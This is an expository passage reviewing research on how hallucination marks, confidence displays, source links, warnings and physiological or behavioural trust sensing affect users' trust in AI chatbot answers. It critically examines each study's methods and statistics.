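Software can avoid much of the confusion between wording and fact by comparing each sentence with a document that should support it. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested marks based on this kind of comparison with 12 people, who answered quiz questions about invented company documents. Participants could read an AI's response, which sometimes contained planted errors, and could also open the documents.

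GPT-5 compared each sentence of the responses with the documents. It flagged all 104 false or unsupported sentences and wrongly flagged 19 of the 501 sound ones. This means that about 85% of the flagged sentences were false or unsupported, and all the unflagged ones were sound.

| Display | Quiz answers right |
| --- | --- |
| No marks | 78.1% |
| One colour for all doubtful sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
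| Separate colours and a short explanation | 86.9% |

All three kinds of mark significantly improved accuracy over no marks. The differences between them could be due to chance, although participants ranked the version with explanations as the most useful. Participants opened the documents about 9 times per 20 responses with explanations, compared with 12 times with colours alone. This is only weak evidence that some people read the explanation instead of the source.

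The marks were unusually accurate because GPT-5 had also written the responses and the planted errors were fairly clear-cut. In another test, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on half of the responses. People answered 78.6% of the quiz questions correctly for those responses and 90.0% for the others. The two halves used different questions, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

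Detectors do less well on a broader set of errors. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that a language model prompted to locate false passages marked at least part of 75% of them (7,542 of 10,066). The paper attributes 64% of the misses to mistakes in the human labels. If so, the model missed about one real error in nine. It also often misjudged where the false passages began or ended. When it marked too much, it included 23 extra words on average, so a user would still have to find the error within the marked text.

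### Choosing what to check in a long answer

A long answer may contain more doubtful claims than anyone has time to check. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people aged 18 to 26 each reviewed two long answers before passing them to an imaginary teammate, with only five checks per answer. In one answer, every sentence was labelled as having low, medium or high support. For the other, participants used the U-Lens tool, which gives a ranked list of doubtful items, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. An item can be a single word, a passage or an apparent contradiction between two sentences.

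Both versions used the same kind of score. To build it, the researchers used a language model with web search to label 7,059 words, sentences and passages from other answers as supported or not. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict those labels from token probabilities and similar signals. The score therefore estimates whether a claim is true rather than how predictable its wording is.

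With U-Lens, people used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements without errors, compared with 1.75 with the sentence labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Although nearly every check with U-Lens was on a real error, people judged only 72.5% of the checked items correctly, compared with 62.5% with the labels, a difference that was not significant in so small a study. U-Lens changed the ranking, the size of the marks and the explanations together, so the study can't show which of these saved time.

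### When marks help people find errors

Marks also affect how people treat the unmarked text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which estimates uncertainty for individual passages, warns that users may reasonably assume someone has checked the unmarked text. Six of the 18 people in the study by Mei and colleagues worried that following the suggested items fragmented their reading, and one admitted not reading the unmarked parts very carefully.

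A simple calculation shows when this becomes harmful. Let $b$ be the chance that a user checks any given claim when there are no marks. With marks, let $m$ be the chance that they check a marked claim and $u$ the chance that they check an unmarked one. If the marks cover a share $r$ of the errors, the user checks more of the errors than before only when

$$rm + (1-r)u > b, \quad \text{or} \quad r > \frac{b-u}{m-u}.$$

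Suppose a user would check 30% of claims without marks, but checks 80% of marked claims and 10% of unmarked ones. The marks then help the user check more of the errors only if they cover more than about 29% of them. If they cover 75%, the user checks 62.5% of the errors, about twice as many as without marks. If they cover only 15%, which could easily happen when marks are based on how improbable the wording is, the user checks 20.5%, fewer than without marks. False alarms also matter, because a user who keeps finding that marked claims are correct will stop checking them.

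Checking a claim helps only if it reveals the error. In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and note that people can check an answer without finding the error. They find cues about specific weaknesses more promising than general warnings, although the evidence is limited.

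Showing the conflicting evidence next to the mark can make checks more successful. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a summary that says a law applies to employers with "twenty or more employees". The method marks only "twenty" and points to "four to fifteen" in the source, so a reader can see the mistake at once. This method already has the source, but a chatbot that answers a medical question from memory would first have to find a reliable document. A mark based on the wrong document could lead the user to reject a correct answer.

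## Confidence labels, sources and warnings in consumer chatbots

The main consumer chatbots show users less about uncertainty than most displays researchers have tested. They show a general warning that the AI can be wrong and link to sources for some answers. Google's Gemini has a permanent footnote, "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", quoted in BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*. Some of its answers also have a Sources button or links in the text, though Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* notes that not all do.

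ChatGPT cites sources when it uses web search or its deep research tool. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that the model may express high confidence in a wrong answer and advises users to open the links when accuracy matters. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* tells people not to treat Claude as their only source.

None of these help pages describes a confidence score beside an answer. An older Google help page, *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, described something closer to a score, a button that ran a Google search on the statements in an answer. It marked a statement green if the search found similar content, and orange if it found different content or nothing relevant. Google's current page on sources doesn't mention the button.

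### What people take "85% confident" to mean

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) examines how people might respond if a chatbot showed its confidence. In March 2025, the researchers, some of whom worked at Meta during the project, interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups of a chat on a medicine's side effects. In one version, the first answer showed a confidence of 85% and the second 30%.

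The interviewees all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence figure meant. Some read it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the text that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked the answer, so the user didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

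These readings lead to very different expectations. Suppose an answer about a medicine makes 20 separate claims. If 85% is the share of the text that is right, three of the claims are wrong. If it is the chance that the whole answer is right, and errors in different claims are independent, each claim is right with probability $q$, where

$$q^{20} = 0.85, \quad \text{so} \quad q \approx 0.992.$$

The second reader then expects only about 0.16 wrong claims, while the first expects nearly 20 times as many. A reader who takes 85% as proof that the claims were already checked may expect no errors and see no reason to open the leaflet.

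A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each reading is, but some participants in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues also didn't understand where the percentages came from. Warren and colleagues suggest explaining in the interface what a score represents and what it is based on. For example, a chatbot could state that about 85 of every 100 answers with this mark are right. That would be honest only if someone had measured that rate for similar questions.

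### Labels, percentages and source icons

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because numbers seemed more exact. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues compared the two in an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

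The screenshots also differed in what accompanied the answer:

- nothing
- a small label, "high confidence" or "low confidence"
- the same message in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons
- source icons with confident or cautious wording in the answer

Participants rated the answer's accuracy on a five-point scale. Across the four displays that expressed confidence, the average rating was 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. This difference was about a sixth of the typical variation in people's ratings, which was about 0.9 points. It was statistically clear only because more than 4,000 people had seen one of these displays.

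Whether the answer was right made no more difference than that (3.78 against 3.63). Participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, so an informative signal could have helped them a lot. But the researchers assigned high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike. The experiment therefore shows how much a confidence display shifts first impressions, but not how well people would use one that was usually correct.

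Percentages got the lowest trust ratings of all the displays, despite what the interviews might suggest. They rated significantly below the small labels and the source icons, though the gaps were only 0.13 and 0.16 of the usual spread in ratings. This is weak evidence for choosing labels. The ratings combine high and low confidence, and "30%" may sound worse than "low confidence", while "85%" may sound less certain than "high confidence". Higher trust was also not necessarily better, since it included trust in wrong answers. The format did not significantly change how strongly the level of confidence affected perceived accuracy.

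Source icons had the highest average accuracy rating (3.79), although no two displays differed significantly on this measure. The screenshots were static, so participants could not open the sources, and any benefit to the chatbot's image came from the appearance of evidence.

Medical answers got lower accuracy and trust ratings than answers on the other two topics, whatever the display. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators also had less effect on medical answers, but they found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level in the accuracy ratings.

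### When the answer turns out to be wrong

Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again. Trust no longer differed significantly between the displays, but it now differed by almost two standard deviations between right and wrong answers. The displays' small effect before participants knew the outcome is the more serious finding, because users need a confidence signal when deciding whether to check an answer. The signal has little to add once they know the outcome, so the later result doesn't count against confidence displays.

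The level of confidence shown did affect how much trust people lost. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Across all answers, it fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues report especially large falls after confident errors, and suggest that these errors break an expectation the indicator created. One interviewee, asked to imagine a confident error, expected to be "very mad" and probably to stop using AI.

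Part of the larger fall may have occurred because high confidence had raised people's initial impression, so they started from a higher level. A bigger drop therefore doesn't prove that they ended up with less trust. Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game is better evidence of lasting damage, because it followed people through dozens of normal answers after the confident errors.

The researchers infer that a chatbot should err on the side of showing low confidence. That would reduce confident errors, but the chatbot would also show low confidence in many correct answers. In the photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, an underconfident AI helped people less than a calibrated AI that was equally accurate.

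All these results concern impressions of a single screenshot. Participants had no decision to make, so the study did not measure reliance.

### Do people open the sources?

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 regular AI users in the US in May 2025. Of these, 947 said they verified a chatbot's answers some of the time, 14 said they always did and 39 said they never did. Searching online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common methods, while asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes.

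*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tracked whether 308 people opened the links under an AI's answers. Each person received four answers with links. Most of them (189) never opened a link, while 45 opened links for all four answers.

The participants answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question they saw one prepared response from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The response gave the answer alone or with an explanation, three links, or both. The researchers checked the links and found them real, relevant and generally accurate.

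| | Answer only | Explanation | Links | Explanation and links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed when right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Followed when wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Difference | −11.0 points | −4.6 points | +5.2 points | +3.0 points |
| Final answer right overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

When the AI gave only an answer, people followed it more often if it was wrong than if it was right. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible.

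Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, as a good signal should. Highlighted words tended to move both rates in the same direction. Overreliance remained high with links, as people still followed 68% of the wrong answers. Links also made people more confident in their final answer even when the AI was wrong, with average confidence rising from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

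Whether a chatbot should give links alone or add an explanation depends on how often it is right. If it is right on a share $a$ of questions, the two displays lead to equal accuracy when

$$0.734a + 0.318(1-a) = 0.799a + 0.231(1-a),$$

which gives $a \approx 0.57$. Above that, explanation and links together lead to more right answers. For 1,000 questions and an AI that is right on 900, links alone would prevent about nine wrong answers from getting through, but people would reject nearly 60 more right ones. That could still be a good trade for medicine doses and a poor one for trivia. The calculation assumes that people would follow advice at the same rates if much less of it were wrong, which nobody has tested here.

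Opening a link seems to help people when the AI is wrong, but most of their answers were still incorrect. In these cases, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Across all answers with links, people who opened one took about twice as long (2.1 minutes instead of 1.1). Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people opened links.

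The links in real products may also be worse than those in the experiment. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* warns that ChatGPT can misunderstand a source, misquote it or mix up details from several. A user who doesn't open the link may be reassured by it even when the page doesn't support the answer. Warren and colleagues' interviewees asked for a short excerpt from the source beside each claim, which would make checking easier. Users would also see some mistakes immediately, as long as the software copied the excerpt exactly.

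### Contradictions as a warning

An answer can also reveal an error by contradicting itself. In three of Theta's 12 wrong responses with explanations, the details didn't fit the answer. One response answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of the continent's people in Brazil.

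People followed 69.7% of these inconsistent responses and 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. The contradictions evidently made some people more cautious, as several explained in their comments. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions.

The evidence for that is weak. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference. An AI can also give the right dose and then contradict itself in the explanation, but none of the right answers in the study did this, so the study can't show how often people would reject such an answer. Consistency is also no evidence that an explanation is true, since most of the wrong explanations were consistent.

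### Would a more detailed warning help?

A general warning can't show which answers are doubtful, but it could still help if it helped users learn which kinds of question are risky. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 US adults in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. Of these, 116 saw only the standard line, "AI can make mistakes", below a simulated chat. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk, with an example from a conversation about health and an explanation of what was wrong with the response.

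Some groups read about general risks of language models and others about health-specific risks. Half of the card conditions also included an explanation of how language models work, for example that they generate text from probabilities. Everyone then read the same five AI conversations, on diabetes, depressive feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

Average trust in AI for health information was 2.73 on a five-point scale among people who read the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the standard line. The cards lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation ($d = -0.45$). Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones did ($d = -0.26$). Explaining how language models work had no clear additional effect.

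The cards did not make participants more confident in deciding when and whether to use AI for health information. Their confidence ratings were 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but few mentioned what they would verify or how.

### Differences by knowledge of AI

The effects depended on how much people already knew about language models, which Zhou and colleagues measured with a two-question test at the start. Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least trusted AI most and were most confident in deciding when to use it.

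For each extra right answer on the test, the cards' effect on trust was 0.31 points less negative, and their effect on decision confidence was 0.42 points more positive. The average score was 1.08, so the overall differences of −0.40 in trust and −0.12 in decision confidence are rough estimates of the effects at that score.

| Right answers on the test | Estimated effect on trust | Estimated effect on confidence in deciding |
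| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The cards mostly made the least informed people more doubtful, and only the best informed became surer of their decisions. These estimates are uncertain because two questions are a crude test of knowledge, the analysis was exploratory, and the trust result was only just significant (p = 0.033). People who are less fond of analytical thinking also tended to lose confidence after reading the cards.

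Losing some confidence may benefit people who know little about language models but feel certain about when to use them. Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as a corrective for excessive trust. But the study did not establish how accurate the AI's health answers were, so it can't show that 3.13 was too much trust or that 2.73 was closer to the right amount. It also did not measure whether people followed any advice.

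Some evidence suggests that people applied the information selectively. After reading the cards, they shifted from AI towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition, but not significantly for the other three uses. For emotional companionship, people preferred AI to web search whether or not they had read the cards.

The standard warning is still largely untested. Every group in this experiment saw it, and Bo and colleagues found only weak evidence for disclaimers. Microsoft's design guidance page *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* presents Gemini's warning as an example of good practice, but adds that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them with actual users. The detailed cards would be hard to use in a product. Participants had to wait five seconds on each card, rate its importance and say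 whether they already knew the information, and few people would do that before asking a health question.

### How users reply in real conversations

Recorded conversations show what people do without an experimenter's instructions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of an AI's answer and the user's next message. The exchanges came from two collections covering 2023 to 2025, one of chats that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and one of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to release.

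In the 368,644 exchanges where the user responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% of the AI's answers invoked an outside authority, such as research, experts or reports, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to contain one.

The gap on users' screens was probably smaller, because the saved records for ChatGPT and Gemini don't preserve all the source panels that users may have seen. The software that detected claims of authority also made mistakes. A reviewer checked about 20 detected cases and agreed with 67%, which would reduce the share with such claims to about 21%. That is still about 16 times the share with a web address. Perplexity's records do preserve sources, and about 40% of its answers with citation-like wording had no saved source.

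Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort users' replies and see how they related to the wording of the answers. Users either asked for support ("What is your source?"), disputed the answer by saying it was wrong or offering a correction, or continued without visibly questioning it. They asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the relevant exchanges.

The researchers report the association as a relative risk ratio. For requests for support, it is

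$$\text{RRR} = \frac{\Pr(\text{ask} \mid \text{uncertain}) \,/\, \Pr(\text{carry on} \mid \text{uncertain})}{\Pr(\text{ask} \mid \text{other}) \,/\, \Pr(\text{carry on} \mid \text{other})},$$

where "uncertain" means that the answer contained uncertain wording and "other" that it didn't. A value of 1 means no association. The estimates allow for differences in the AI model, the opening topic, the length of the answer and the stage of the conversation.

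Uncertain wording had a ratio of 1.10 for requests for support and 1.04 for disputes. These differences are small. If 1,000 answers without uncertain wording led to 120 requests for support and 160 disputes, while 720 users carried on, the ratios imply about 130 requests, 163 disputes and 707 users carrying on for 1,000 answers with uncertain wording. That is about 13 more requests and disputes combined.

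The pattern also varied with the task. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, uncertain wording was associated with slightly more requests for support (1.08) but fewer disputes (0.86). Someone fixing a computer may read "this might be the driver" as an invitation to investigate together. A reviewer agreed with only 72% of a small sample of labels from the software that detected uncertain wording, and such errors would tend to make a real association look weaker.

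These ratios can't show that uncertain wording caused anyone to question an answer. A chatbot may hedge more on difficult questions, where users would be doubtful anyway, and the analysis didn't measure difficulty. In a version of the analysis with coarser controls, answers with web addresses had ratios of 1.73 for requests for support and 1.86 for disputes, but this doesn't show that links make people suspicious. Users may have received links because they had already asked for evidence, or may have opened one and found a mistake.

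Transcripts mostly don't show when people check an answer outside the chat. A patient who rings a pharmacist about a dose, finds that it is right and returns with another question is counted as carrying on. If the patient never returns, the exchange isn't in the data because there is no next message. In the experiment with first-person hedges, the clearest change was in people's own web searches, which these records would miss.

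Biswas and Lin also did not assess whether the answers were right, so the records can't show whether users questioned the wrong ones.

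## Estimating a user's trust from body signals and behaviour

The displays described so far give the same warning to everyone who receives the same answer. A patient who was about to ring the pharmacist sees it, and so does one who was about to swallow the tablet. A system that could tell these two people apart could warn only the second, just before the mistake. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed for this idea. The software keeps one running estimate of the user's trust, $H$, and another of how much trust the system deserves, $M$, and tracks the difference at each moment $t$:

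$$\Delta_t = H_t - M_t.$$

The software treats the user as trusting too much if the difference rises above a threshold $\tau$, and too little if it falls below $-\tau$. In either case, it shows the user a warning and sends the language model an instruction.

To use this formula, a developer needs a value for $H$. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) points out that calibrating trust requires measuring it, and that most ways of measuring it depend on the context. Questionnaires also interrupt the user, and few people would fill one in before acting on each answer. Some researchers therefore try trust inference, which estimates trust from body signals or behaviour.

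### Brain waves and skin conductance in a simulated car

Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, built a trust sensor at Purdue University that uses two body signals. They recorded brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltage changes, and measured skin conductance, also called galvanic skin response, between two fingers. Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, and people involuntarily sweat more when they are aroused. Hu, Akash and colleagues (2016) mention in an earlier report on the sensor, *Real-Time Sensing of Trust in Human-Machine Interactions*, that polygraph tests have used skin conductance for decades.

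Participants imagined driving a car whose sensor reported either an obstacle or a clear road. After each report they chose "trust" or "distrust", then learned whether they had chosen correctly. The sensor was always right in reliable trials and right half the time in faulty trials. The analysis covers 45 people and the first 40 of their 100 trials. Each person had the reliable and faulty trials in separate blocks, and the order of the blocks varied between people.

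The researchers cut the recording between each report and the person's response into one-second pieces, each overlapping the next by half. This gave about 129 pieces per person. They calculated 149 features from each piece, such as the average frequency at one electrode, the correlation between two electrodes, and the size of fast changes in skin conductance. All but two of the features came from the EEG.

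There were more features than pieces of data, so some features would separate the two kinds of trial by chance. The researchers first ranked the features by how much they differed between similar pieces from different kinds of trial, and kept the best 60. They then added and removed features one at a time until the error rate stopped falling. One version of the sensor used the same 12 features for everyone, while the other used a separate set selected for each person.

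The classifier fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class. For a new piece with features $x$, the probability of trust is

$$\Pr(\text{trust} \mid x) = \frac{\pi_T f_T(x)}{\pi_T f_T(x) + \pi_D f_D(x)},$$

where $f_T$ and $f_D$ are the distributions fitted to the "trust" and "distrust" pieces, and $\pi_T$ and $\pi_D$ are the shares of pieces in each class.

| | Same features for everyone | Features chosen for each person |
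| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of features | 12 | 4.3 on average |
| Average accuracy | 71% | 79% |
| Accuracy for the worst and best person | 55% and 99.9% | 62% and 100% |
| "Trust" pieces recognised | 64–65% | 73% |
| "Distrust" pieces recognised | 75–79% | 83% |

### What the Purdue classifier learned

These percentages show how well the classifier distinguished reliable trials from faulty ones. Akash and colleagues labelled every piece of data from a reliable trial "trust" and every piece from a faulty trial "distrust", whichever button the participant had pressed. They justified this labelling with responses from 581 online participants, who on average trusted the car's sensor in reliable trials and distrusted it in faulty ones. Purdue University's *New models sense human trust in smart machines* (2018) presents this as validation of the method.

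The online results support the labels for an average person, but not for a particular person at a particular second. One participant took five trials to settle on a new level of trust after the sensor's reliability changed, although the labels for those trials had already switched.

A more serious problem is that the labels cannot represent overtrust. The users who most need a warning are those who keep trusting a faulty sensor, but the labels mark them as distrusting it. A classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would miss every such case.

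The order of the trials could also explain the accuracy. Each person's reliable and faulty trials came in separate blocks, so gradual changes during the session, such as in tiredness, practice or the contact between electrode and skin, could help a classifier tell them apart. Varying the order between people cancels such drift in a group average, but it doesn't help here because the researchers trained a separate classifier on each person's data.

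The way they tested the classifiers probably raised the accuracy too. They split each person's pieces at random into five parts and predicted each part with a classifier trained on the other four. A piece with an overlapping neighbour on each side then has at least one of those neighbours in the training data with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^2 = 96\%.$$

Such a neighbour shares half of its signal with the test piece. For the version with individual features, the researchers also chose the features using the same pieces on which they later measured accuracy.

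Akash and colleagues didn't test either version on people outside its training data. They chose the 12 common features using 33 people and checked them on the other 12 people, with an average accuracy of 73%, but they trained a new classifier on each of those 12 people's recordings. The check suggests that the list of features carries over to other people, but it doesn't show that the sensor would work for a new person without labelled trials first.

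The last 60 trials would have been a harder test, because the car's sensor switched back and forth between reliable and faulty, and a classifier that only tracked the passage of time would have failed. Akash and colleagues used those trials for a separate model of how trust changes.

### Faces, music and health information

Newer studies tried signals that are easier to record than a full EEG, and some tested their predictions on new people. Shamszare and Choudhury (2025), in *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction*, filmed people's faces and measured their skin conductance while they used an app about ADHD. Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, recorded EEG and pupil size while people listened to recommended music. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) tracked eye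 movements, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature while people read health information.

| | Faces and skin conductance | Music | Health information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60 | 28 analysed | 40, fewer for some signals |
| What counted as trust | Choosing the AI's recommendation over a human's | A rating after every ten songs | A questionnaire after each text |
| Prediction tested on new people? | Apparently yes, on 12 decisions | No prediction of trust | Yes, on each person in turn |
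| Main result | 83% accuracy | Brain activity differed between recommenders | 73% accuracy |

The 83% in the face study means the software correctly predicted 10 of 12 decisions. In eight of the 12, people had chosen the AI's recommendation, so a program that always predicted "AI" would have scored 67%. Shamszare and Choudhury instead compared their models with a baseline that always predicted the rarer choice and so scored 33%, which makes the result look more impressive. Software with a true accuracy of 67% would get at least 10 of 12 right about 18% of the time.

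Twelve decisions are also too few to support finer comparisons. Shamszare and Choudhury report that combining face and skin signals improved prediction, but the face alone got the same 10 out of 12 right. The combination had a higher AUROC, 0.87 against 0.78. AUROC compares each decision of one kind with each of the other, and with eight of one and four of the other there are only 32 pairs, so the gap amounts to about three pairs. They also found that signals recorded three to six seconds before a decision gave better accuracy than those from the last three seconds, and suggest that signs of trust appear early, but the difference was only one decision.

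The music study measured trust directly but did not try to predict it. Before each song, a recommender told participants whether they would like it. One recommender was right 80% of the time, one 50% and one 20%, and participants trusted the more accurate recommenders more from the first ten songs.

Brain activity in the theta band (4–8 Hz) near the front of the head was highest with the 50%-accurate recommender, followed by the 20% one, and lowest with the 80% one. Theta activity did not differ significantly between the two less accurate recommenders, although people trusted one more than the other.

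Cheung and colleagues suggest that the stronger theta activity with the 50% recommender reflects greater uncertainty. The 50% recommender's messages carried no information, while anyone could use the 20% recommender by expecting the opposite of what it said. Participants seem to have started doing this, because the researchers' model of their ratings estimated higher expectations after a "dislike" message from the 20% recommender than after a "like" message. A trust sensor built on theta activity might therefore respond to how unpredictable a system is. That could be useful, but a user can find a system predictable without trusting it.

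Sun and colleagues ran the strongest test of whether models can predict trust in people they were not trained on. Each participant read 12 answers to health questions and rated their trust in each one. The answers were labelled as coming from a human professional or an AI, regardless of who had written them. The researchers split the ratings at the median into high and low trust, so guessing would be right about half the time. They then predicted each person's ratings with models trained only on the other participants' data.

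The best model used eye movements alone and was right 73% of the time. Its accuracy would probably be lower on a new group of people, because it was picked as the best of ten models, whose accuracy on eye movements ranged from 51% to 73%. Adding heart, skin conductance and temperature data did not raise the best accuracy, and none of those signals correlated significantly with trust. They did help predict the trust score itself, where the best model explained 35% of the variation with all the signals and 25% with eye movements alone.

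The questionnaire may have produced some of the signal in the eye movements. People who trusted a text less moved their eyes more over the part of the screen where they rated it. If the models relied on those movements, they would lose this signal in a product without the questionnaire. People also trusted answers more when they already knew about the question, and they may read familiar material differently whether or not they trust it.

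### Decision time and mouse movement

Cameras, headsets and finger electrodes are awkward to use outside a laboratory, while any website can record clicks and cursor movement. Researchers usually expect someone who trusts an AI to accept its advice more often, decide faster and move the cursor more directly to the answer. Dechant, Poeller and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics*, tested the expectations about decision speed and cursor movement with 146 people. Participants judged whether tweets were offensive, with advice from a simulated AI that was 90% accurate in one round and 60% in the other. After each of 40 tweets, they rated their trust in the AI and their confidence in their own decision.

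The table gives standardised effects. An effect of −0.07 means that when trust is one standard deviation higher, decision time is 0.07 standard deviations shorter.

| | Effect of trust | Effect of own confidence | Variation explained by the full model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision time | −0.07 | −0.13 | 3% |
| Time before the cursor moves | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.12 | 1.6% |
| Average cursor speed | 0.12 | 0.17 | 8% |
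| Maximum cursor speed | 0.05 | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.8% |
| Distance travelled | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.9% |

Most of these effects are statistically clear, because there were 5,840 trials, but they are far too small to read one person's trust from one decision. If trust and a behaviour both follow bell-shaped distributions with a correlation of $r$, the chance of guessing correctly from the behaviour whether trust is above or below its median is

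$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

Treating trust's effect on average speed as a correlation of 0.12 gives 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Age had a larger effect on speed (−0.18) than trust did. Dechant and colleagues conclude that these measures may not explain enough to be used on their own.

Quick decisions are also an unreliable sign of trust. People who were confident in their own judgement decided quickly regardless of whether they trusted the AI. When the AI was only 60% accurate, people with low trust also tended to decide very quickly, perhaps because they had stopped considering its advice.

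Looking time has the same problem. In the health study, people looked longer at the label naming the source when they trusted the text more. *In the user's eyes we find trust* (Dechant, Lukashova-Sanz and Wahl, 2023) predicts that people working beside a robot arm will watch it more when they trust it less. The paper is a plan for a virtual-reality experiment and has no results. Both patterns could be true, since reading a label and supervising a machine are different activities, but a developer would then have to establish what a long look means for each new screen.

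Whether a user accepts advice is easier to interpret than body signals, at least when the software also has a measure of how good the advice was. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes one study that aimed to detect misplaced trust by combining eye tracking with how often people relied on an AI, then comparing the result with the AI's capability.

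### Adaptive trust calibration

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, used only the user's choices, not body signals. Their software checks whether a person is relying on an AI when they would do better alone, and shows a cue only then. They reason that someone who always relies on a system never sees how they would have done without it, and so needs an outside prompt to reconsider.

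The method uses three probabilities. $P_{\text{auto}}$ is the chance that the AI does a task correctly, $P_{\text{trust}}$ is the user's estimate of that chance, and $P_{\text{man}}$ is the chance that the user does the task correctly alone. The user also has an estimate of their own ability, $\hat{P}_{\text{man}}$. Okamura and Yamada define over-trust as

$$P_{\text{trust}} > \hat{P}_{\text{man}} \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}},$$

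which means that the user thinks the AI is the better of the two when it is actually the worse. The software can't observe the first inequality, so it infers it whenever the user chooses to rely on the AI.

In an online experiment, 116 people flew a simulated drone along a road with 30 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone look for potholes or inspect a photograph themselves. The drone was 90% accurate in good weather and 50% accurate in bad weather. The researchers designed the photographs so that people would be right more than 75% of the time on average. An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability.

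The detection rule is short. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the person chose the drone at checkpoint $i$ while it was the less accurate of the two, and 0 otherwise. From the third checkpoint onwards, the software shows a cue when

$$o_i = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad o_{i-1} + o_{i-2} \geq 1.$$

It therefore takes two lapses within three checkpoints to trigger the cue. If a person chooses the drone with probability $p$ at each checkpoint during a long spell of bad weather, the cue appears at a fraction $p\,[1-(1-p)^2]$ of checkpoints. This is 7% for someone who uses the drone 20% of the time and 89% for someone who uses it 90% of the time.

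The researchers compared four cues: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, and a speech balloon warning that the choice might not be a good idea. People who got no cue kept relying on the drone in bad weather, even though the indicator showed that the drone's reliability had dropped. The cues significantly changed people's choices. One of the cue groups also became significantly better than the no-cue group at telling damaged road from sound road, as measured by $d'$.

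This is better evidence for a practical system than the accuracy of any body-signal classifier in this section, because the cue changed what people did. It also suggests why a permanent footnote on a chatbot may do little, since people seem to have stopped noticing the indicator even though it held the same information as the cue. However, the study did not include a group that saw a cue as soon as the weather changed regardless of what they were choosing, so part of the benefit may come from a sudden signal at the right time rather than from detecting over-trust.

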